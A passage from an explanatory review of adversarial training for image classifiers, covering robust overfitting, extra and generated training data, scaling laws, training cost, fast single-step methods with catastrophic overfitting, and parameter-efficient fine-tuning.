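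MixedNUTS runs both networks on every image, so it needs more memory and computation than the robust network alone. Its robust accuracy also depends on how well attackers can target the combination. It was 70.08% under standard AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version that its designers ran.

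## Do more data and larger models close the gap?

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, which suggests that they need more data. The way their robust accuracy changes during training also suggests this. Since 2019, researchers have raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training larger networks on many more images.

### Robust overfitting

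An ordinary image classifier can memorise its training images, but training it for a very long time seldom lowers its test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

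The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

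The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets aside some training images, regularly measures robust accuracy on them, and keeps the weights that scored best. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside, Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% robust test accuracy with a small ResNet. Choosing the weights on the test set itself, which would bias the result, gave only 53.3%.

Early stopping also explains some of the apparent progress in training methods. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES came from weights saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% under the same attack, so most of the reported advantage of TRADES came from stopping early.

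Rice and colleagues also tried other common ways to reduce overfitting, including penalising large weights, blanking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. None of these did as well by the end of training as early stopping. Widening the network improved its best robust accuracy but did not stop the later decline. Only adding a large set of extra images clearly improved on early stopping, raising the small ResNet's best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

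### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. In their main example, the points in each class follow a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta$ for one class and $-\theta$ for the other. The task is to tell which class a point came from.

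Suppose there are 10,000 input values, each entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees a single example from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier scores a new point. The score is typically about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

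An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can match every change to the sign of its weight, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The weights have an average size of about 4.1, so the attack moves the score by about $0.5 \times 4.1 \times 10{,}000 \approx 20{,}000$. Robust accuracy is therefore close to zero. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks to a standard deviation of 1, so the attack moves the score by only about 5,800. The classifier is then right more than 99.9% of the time even under attack.

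Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is a general feature of the task. When the noise is in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number $n$ needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, so a cleverer method cannot avoid it. For a fixed budget, the extra data needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$.

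The result depends heavily on the data, though. In a second task, with inputs of $+1$ and $-1$ like Nakkiran's, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that rounds its inputs needs no more examples than an ordinary classifier. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST is so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. When they trained on subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy, as the theory would predict for a dataset where rounding doesn't help.

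### Unlabelled images

Labelling images is expensive, but much of the extra data may not need labels, because training can reward consistent answers without using the correct ones, as TRADES does. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the additional examples in Schmidt and colleagues' task can all be unlabelled. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples guesses labels for the rest, and each example is multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, before averaging. If a third of the guesses are wrong, the average gets shorter but still points in nearly the right direction.

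Their practical method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a weight that controls how much the pseudo-labelled images count.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They used a classifier to pick images that resembled the ten classes and excluded near-copies of test images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES on the enlarged dataset reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under their strongest attack, about seven points more than TRADES without the extra images. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 59.53%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset gave 96.4% clean accuracy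 but no robustness, so the extra images improve robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

In an experiment on SVHN, extra training images improved robust accuracy almost as much without their labels as with them. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images with their labels removed raised it to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels raised it to 86.4%.

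The additional images need to be relevant. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues saw smaller gains when half of them were random pictures. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of additional images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but warns that a larger selection will include more images that belong to none of the ten classes. The additional images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its owners withdrew after people found offensive pictures in it.

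### Generated images

Researchers next asked whether a generative model, trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, could supply the additional data. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. Their model generated images without labels, so an ordinary classifier with 95.7% test accuracy supplied pseudo-labels. They then minimised

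$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\right],$$

where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $\alpha$ is the share of real images. In practice, each training batch contains real and generated images in this fixed proportion, and the attack alters both kinds.

Even very poor images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry, barely recognisable samples from it. Training on a mix of 80% real images and 20% of these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. Samples from the diffusion model, mixed in the best proportion, raised it by 6.29 points. Training on a million diffusion samples alone gave better results than training on the 50,000 real images.

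Generated images also helped when their labels were quite inaccurate. With pseudo-labels from a classifier that was 74.5% accurate, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

The gains held across network sizes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without 100 million generated images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 images only | With generated images |
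|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 | 66.10 |

The smallest network trained with generated images was more robust than the largest trained without them. The largest network gained the most from the generated images, so the benefits of size and data add up.

Cropping, blending or patching existing images had helped much less, and Gowal and colleagues give a plausible reason. When they blended pairs of training images, 90% of the blends were closer to a training image than to a test image or another blend. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 29.3% of the diffusion model's samples and a test image for 29.2%, so the samples were not just slight variations on the training set.

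Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, made the older techniques more effective by combining them with weight averaging. The averaged weights follow $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$ after each training step, with $\tau$ close to 1, and the final classifier uses $\theta'$. Averaging works best when successive versions of the network perform about equally well, so robust overfitting limits its benefit. Replacing part of each image with part of another reduced the overfitting and, combined with averaging, raised robust accuracy to 60.07%. Adding generated images raised it to 64.20%.

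### Better generators

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept nearly the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. This model generates images of a requested class, so no separate classifier is needed to label them. For the smaller experiments, they generated five million images and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every image. Real images made up between 20% and 30% of each batch.

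A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same approach also produced a CIFAR-100 network, and both networks beat all earlier ones on RobustBench, including those trained on additional real images.

Their most informative experiment varied only the number of generated images. Each row below describes a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for the same number of steps. Clean accuracy is from the best point in training, and the last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

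| Generated images | Clean | Robust, best | Robust, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 86.15 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 88.20 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 89.71 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 90.76 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 91.13 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 91.24 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes it. Clean accuracy also rises by almost seven points, so limited data also caused much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit comes from the first million images, but larger sets make longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the training time made the best result worse.

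Image quality also mattered. Researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Robust accuracy was 57.8% with one million images of FID 35.5 and 63.4% with FID 1.8. However, Gowal and colleagues found that one rival generator with a better FID than their diffusion model gave a less robust classifier, perhaps because the generator had partly memorised the training set.

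A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 uses no photographs beyond the 50,000 originals, so those must have contained useful information that adversarial training alone did not extract. Training the generator on more real images helps further. On Tiny ImageNet, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%.

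### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on attacked test images. The main one has the form

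$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last, $E'$, is a floor that neither can lower. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality. With the fitted values, and writing $F$ for the FID, the formula becomes

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

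For a network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56, giving a total loss of about 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line from loss to accuracy, which predicts an accuracy of about 74% for this loss. They trained such a network, a WideResNet-94-16, on 300 million different generated images, some used more than once, plus one real image for every seven generated. It holds the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy.

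The formula also showed that earlier researchers had used computation inefficiently. It implies that extra computation should be split about equally between a larger network and more images, but the network that reached 70.69% was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a network less than a third of that size on more images, and reached 71.59%.

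The prospects for further scaling are poor. Even with an unlimited network and unlimited images of FID 1.7, the floor is 0.56, which corresponds to about 84% accuracy. With perfect images, the floor is 0.48 and accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. This is nearly a billion times the number of operations their record network took, which was a little over $10^{21}$.

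These long-range figures are much less certain than the short-range ones because they depend on a billionfold extrapolation, although the formula did predict the results for two generators that were left out of the fit. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a loss floor of 0.52, corresponding to about 87% accuracy. A third method extends the trend of the best runs and has no floor. At $10^{25}$ operations, it gives a loss of 0.50, or about 88% accuracy, while the other two give 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79%. By all three estimates, the next ten points of accuracy require vastly more computing. But the 90% limit applies to current training methods and WideResNets, and a better training method could change it.

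### Images that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% could also mean some test images have no right answer once attacked. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and the people then classified the originals.

The people averaged about 64% on the attacked images, 25 points below their score on the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. One attacked image of a horse, for example, looked like a dog. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to recognise.

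If people would have classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises this to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network is therefore closer to human performance than its official score suggests, but still about 17 points short.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 and the purpose of the test. They also got about 11% of the originals wrong, so some of these tiny images were hard to recognise even before the attack. Because the attack was designed to fool the network, 90.46% does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them. That figure is close to the predicted ceiling for networks, but the two numbers measure different things, and the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

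Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what an image shows. An attack can fool an undefended network with changes that look like faint noise. Most such changes don't fool a robust network, so the attack has to alter the shapes and textures that people also use to recognise objects. This weakens the argument that human vision proves near-perfect robustness is possible on CIFAR-10.

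### Transformers, ImageNet and progress since 2024

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and very small images. RobustBench lists three vision transformers for CIFAR-10, all from the XCiT family and trained with additional data. Their robust accuracy rises with model size, from 56.14% to 57.27% to 57.58%. The largest has 91.73% clean accuracy, two points higher than Carmon and colleagues' convolutional network, but its robust accuracy is two points lower. The training methods differ, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. On ImageNet, the leading network on RobustBench is a transformer.

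Generated images have also helped less on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues added them to the training data for a ResNet-152 and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to only 45.30%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. ImageNet already has over a million training images, and its 1,000 classes are harder to generate well, so a smaller gain is not surprising. The generator they used dates from 2021, and a newer one might do better.

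Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often coloured patterns, pasted objects, blur, changes of artistic style and other alterations made a model misclassify an image it had previously got right. On average, this failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two trends partly overlap. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than models trained on about 155 times as many images. The researchers attribute this to its carefully selected training data.

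Most of these models had only standard training, and the attacks were often plainly visible and did not use gradients. The results therefore show that scale helps with a wide range of altered images, but not that it protects against a white-box attacker.

The April 2026 RobustBench standings for that threat show no progress on CIFAR-10 since 2024. Newer methods such as Robust Alignment have added about a point on small networks trained without additional data, far less than generated images add.

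## How much extra computing does the training need?

Training any network takes more computing when the network is larger or there are more images. Adversarial training multiplies that computing because it computes an attack on every batch of images before the network learns from the batch. Once trained, the network classifies an image as quickly as an undefended one of the same size.

### Counting the passes

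An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. A ten-step PGD attack adds ten more of each, so an adversarial training step takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

That count overstates the extra computing, because some passes need less than others. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic in their own training loop, with one forward pass as the unit. A normal backward pass takes about two units, because each layer computes one gradient for its weights and another to pass back to the layer before. An attack changes only the image, so its backward pass can skip the weight gradients and takes about one unit. The table adds up the units for one step of their training, which uses the TRADES loss.

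| Part of the step | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Clean predictions, for the attack to compare with | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TRADES loss on clean and altered images | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Whole adversarial step | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| Ordinary training step | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An adversarial step in TRADES takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary training step. This is partly because TRADES also trains on the clean images, which doubles the batch for the final backward pass. Standard adversarial training uses only the altered images, so by the same count it takes 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as much computing as ordinary training.

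Measured training times roughly match the estimates from counting passes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes to train with a seven-step attack, which is 6.9 times as long. Counting pairs of passes gives an estimate of 8 times, and the finer count gives 5.7. On ImageNet, one team used 128 GPUs to train against a 30-step attack.

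### Free adversarial training

The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues removes the separate attack passes. The backward pass that computes the weight gradients can also produce the pixel gradient with almost no extra computation. The method uses the weight gradients to update the network and the pixel gradient from the same pass to update the perturbation.

Each use of a batch gives only one attack step, so the trainer uses each batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$. With $m = 8$, a schedule of 200 passes becomes 25, and each image gets eight attack steps per pass. The final perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the next batch contains different images.

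The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.45 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.83 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.94 | 45.94 | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

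With $m = 8$, free training takes a seventh of the time of PGD training but loses some robustness. The two methods seemed to match at first, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports similar accuracies for free training, 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust. In later tests with AutoAttack, RobustBench lists the free network at 41.47%, about 2.6 points below the 44.04% of the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture.

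Free training lost more accuracy on ImageNet. With four P100 GPUs and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50 in 3,016 minutes, with 31.8% robust accuracy. Training against two PGD steps took 10,435 minutes and gave 36.3% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy four points higher. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 reached 36.0% robust accuracy and still took less time than two-step training of the ResNet-50, but the larger network needs more computation every time it classifies an image.

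Free training is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). Another method, YOPO, saves less computing but seems to keep full robustness. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the perturbation directly affects only the network's first layer. YOPO therefore computes the gradient at that layer's output and reuses it for several small updates to the image, which avoids most of the full passes through the network. It scores 44.83% on RobustBench, again with the same architecture.

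### Fast adversarial training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reused the single-step attack that had failed for Mądry and colleagues, changing only its starting point. The attack first adds random noise within the budget, then takes one FGSM step of 1.25 times the budget and clips the result to the allowed range. This needs two pairs of passes per batch.

They also borrowed two techniques from competitions to speed up ordinary training. The learning rate rises steadily and then falls, which cuts the number of passes through the data, and the GPU does much of the arithmetic at half precision. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The last row is the original training by Mądry and colleagues, who used a much wider network and tested it with a weaker attack.

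| Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| Free, with the two techniques | 78.38 | 46.18 | 21 |
| Seven-step PGD, with the two techniques | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |
| Seven-step PGD, original | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,966 |

Wong and colleagues emphasise that they reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, when earlier work had needed 10 hours or more. Most of this gain came from a better schedule, half precision and a small network. With the same three, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack made training only about three times faster. The schedule and half precision did no visible harm to robustness, but the single-step attack reduced it, since seven-step PGD ended 4.6 points ahead with longer training.

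On ImageNet, fast training took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, while free training took 52 hours. Fast training reached 43.4% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255 and 30.2% against perturbations of up to 4/255. Free training was about equally robust, but its accuracy on clean images was three to five percentage points higher.

Wong and colleagues showed that training on such a weak attack can make small MNIST networks truly robust, by computing their exact worst-case accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, the proven accuracy was 96.8% with fast training and 96.7% with PGD training. There is no such proof for CIFAR-10, but the fast network kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Different groups' runs of standard adversarial training on a similar small network give between 44.3% and 46.7%.

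### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly and completely, a problem that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a trainer who tested only with FGSM would think the network had improved.

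Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness on the training images as well as on new ones, usually within a single pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting is slow and affects only new images.

The cause is a change in the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM finds the worst allowed change only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. Suppose that, along the attack direction, the loss is 0.2 at the original image, 3 at a distance of 3/255 and 0.1 at 8/255. A single step of 8/255 passes the peak and ends where the loss is low, while PGD with steps of 2/255 ends up near the peak. Training on the single-step image uses only the low loss, so it doesn't reduce the peak.

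Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a collapsed network that they had trained with steps of 8/255 and tested with FGSM steps of many sizes. It classified most images correctly after a step of 6/255 but did far worse after one of 2/255, although the smaller change should be easier to resist.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the distortion with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point nearby. It equals 1 if the loss is linear and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. In the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Networks with random initial weights start with high alignment, which explains why FGSM training works at first.

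The problem can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, where one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, which removes the in-between values that a random start would add. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so this kind of variety made no difference.

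They showed instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. With budget $\epsilon$, step size $\alpha$ and $d$ input values, its average l2 length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this comes to about $7.1/255 \times \sqrt{d}$, compared with $8/255 \times \sqrt{d}$ for plain FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this is the whole explanation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work just as well, and it did. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8/255. The formula also fits the failure that Wong and colleagues had seen at a step of 16/255, where the shortening disappears and their network's robust accuracy collapsed to 0%.

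With a slightly shorter step, the problem still occurs, but at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255 robust accuracy was zero, and on SVHN it was already zero at 8/255.

### GradAlign and later remedies

The remedy that takes the least computing is early stopping, based on PGD accuracy on a few training images. With plain FGSM, Wong and colleagues used it to get a network with 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended so early.

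Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, prevents the collapse by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty grows when the two gradients point in different directions, so training keeps the loss nearly linear around each image and FGSM remains a good attack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

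| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 77.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

Free training and two-step PGD can also collapse at larger perturbation budgets. GradAlign prevented collapse in every case tested, even at 32/255, but it produced less robust models than ten-step PGD. The gap was 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 10 points on SVHN.

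GradAlign also needs a lot of computing for a single-step method. It has to differentiate through a gradient, so training takes three times as long as FGSM training, or about as long as six pairs of forward and backward passes. Two-step PGD needs only three pairs and did slightly better at 8/255, so GradAlign is worth using only at perturbation sizes where two-step PGD collapses.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, while the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so the difference at 6/255 may be due to chance.

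Later methods try to get the same protection with less computing. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues aligned the network's class scores instead of its gradients, which halved GradAlign's training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the image before the attack. A related method, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did and doesn't clip the result to the budget. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues still listed catastrophic overfitting as one of four major challenges for adversarial training.

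SORA, the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size as the loss surface bends. Let $g$ be the gradient that the attack uses, $p$ its signs, and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image, which the weight update can supply almost for free. SORA keeps a running average $v$ of $p^\top g' / \|g\|_1$ and, at a budget of 8/255, sets the largest step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\frac{16}{255},\; \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\right).$$

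If the loss is linear, $g'$ equals $g$, so $v$ is 1 and the step is at its maximum. The step shrinks to 0.04, or about 10/255, when $v$ is 0.5, and to about 5/255 when $v$ is zero. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$. A similar measure of agreement between the two gradients also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

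On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the adjustment was hardly needed. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 35.5%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the rival methods but found none that did well on both datasets. A remedy that works on the standard benchmarks may therefore fail on a new dataset, which is a reason to check single-step training with a multi-step attack.

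Teymourian and colleagues' results suggest that the collapse depends more on step length than on a lack of variety in the perturbations, which they cite as a partial cause. Removing SORA's step-size rule lowered accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing its random sampling lowered it only to 45.4%.

### Training only some of the weights

Memory can also be a limit, especially for large transformers. Training has to store a gradient for every weight it changes, along with the optimiser's running averages. One way to save memory is to start from a network already trained on ordinary images and adversarially train only a small number of weights. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

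*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, from October 2026, instead trains some of the original weights. The method, SAFT, first runs one pass of adversarial training through the data and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains only the weights with the largest totals. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for three transformers pretrained on ImageNet.

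| Network | Method | Weights trained | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | All weights | 100% | 85.04 | 41.16 |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 5.5% | 79.51 | 38.63 |
| ViT-B | SAFT | 3.6% | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S | All weights | 100% | 83.09 | 40.53 |
| ViT-S | LoRA | 5.1% | 75.57 | 34.97 |
| ViT-S | SAFT | 3.7% | 78.13 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B | All weights | 100% | 72.00 | 35.92 |
| Swin-B | LoRA | 6.9% | 67.29 | 29.85 |
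| Swin-B | SAFT | 4.8% | 67.37 | 33.20 |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA on every network, and by a wide margin on Tiny ImageNet (14.3% against 4.9%). It kept full robustness only on ViT-B. On the other two networks it lost two to three points of robustness, more than the "about 1%" stated in the paper's text, and about five points of clean accuracy. With the MART loss, even ViT-B lost four points of robustness. The baseline is also modest, since a small ResNet-18 trained adversarially from scratch does better under AutoAttack than any of these transformers.

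The choice of weights matters. Training a random 5% of ViT-B's weights gave 11.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Choosing the weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4%, and SAFT's choice gave 44.4%.

SAFT saves no time, because the attack is unchanged and the backward pass still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. On an RTX 4090, 40 passes through the data took 4.8 hours with SAFT and 4.9 hours when training all the weights, and SAFT needs an extra pass to choose which weights to train. LoRA took 7.1 hours. SAFT reduced peak memory only from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB, because intermediate activations took up most of it. The saving should grow with the size of the network. For a transformer with 1.8 billion weights trained with the Adam optimiser, the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser would fall from 26.8 to 13.9 GiB, by the paper's calculation.

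## What does pyramid adversarial training do?

Pyramid adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial images to make it more accurate on ordinary photographs and under distribution shift. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2021) developed it for vision transformers in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* and stated that they were not concerned with adversarial robustness. It is therefore a kind of data augmentation, like random cropping or flipping, except that an attack selects alterations likely to make the current network misclassify the image.

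Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but AdvProp, an earlier method for convolutional networks, showed that training on adversarial images can raise it.

### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained networks on clean and adversarial images together. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

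where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial images. Xie and colleagues used a weight of 1. On its own, this mixture did not help a ResNet-50, whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

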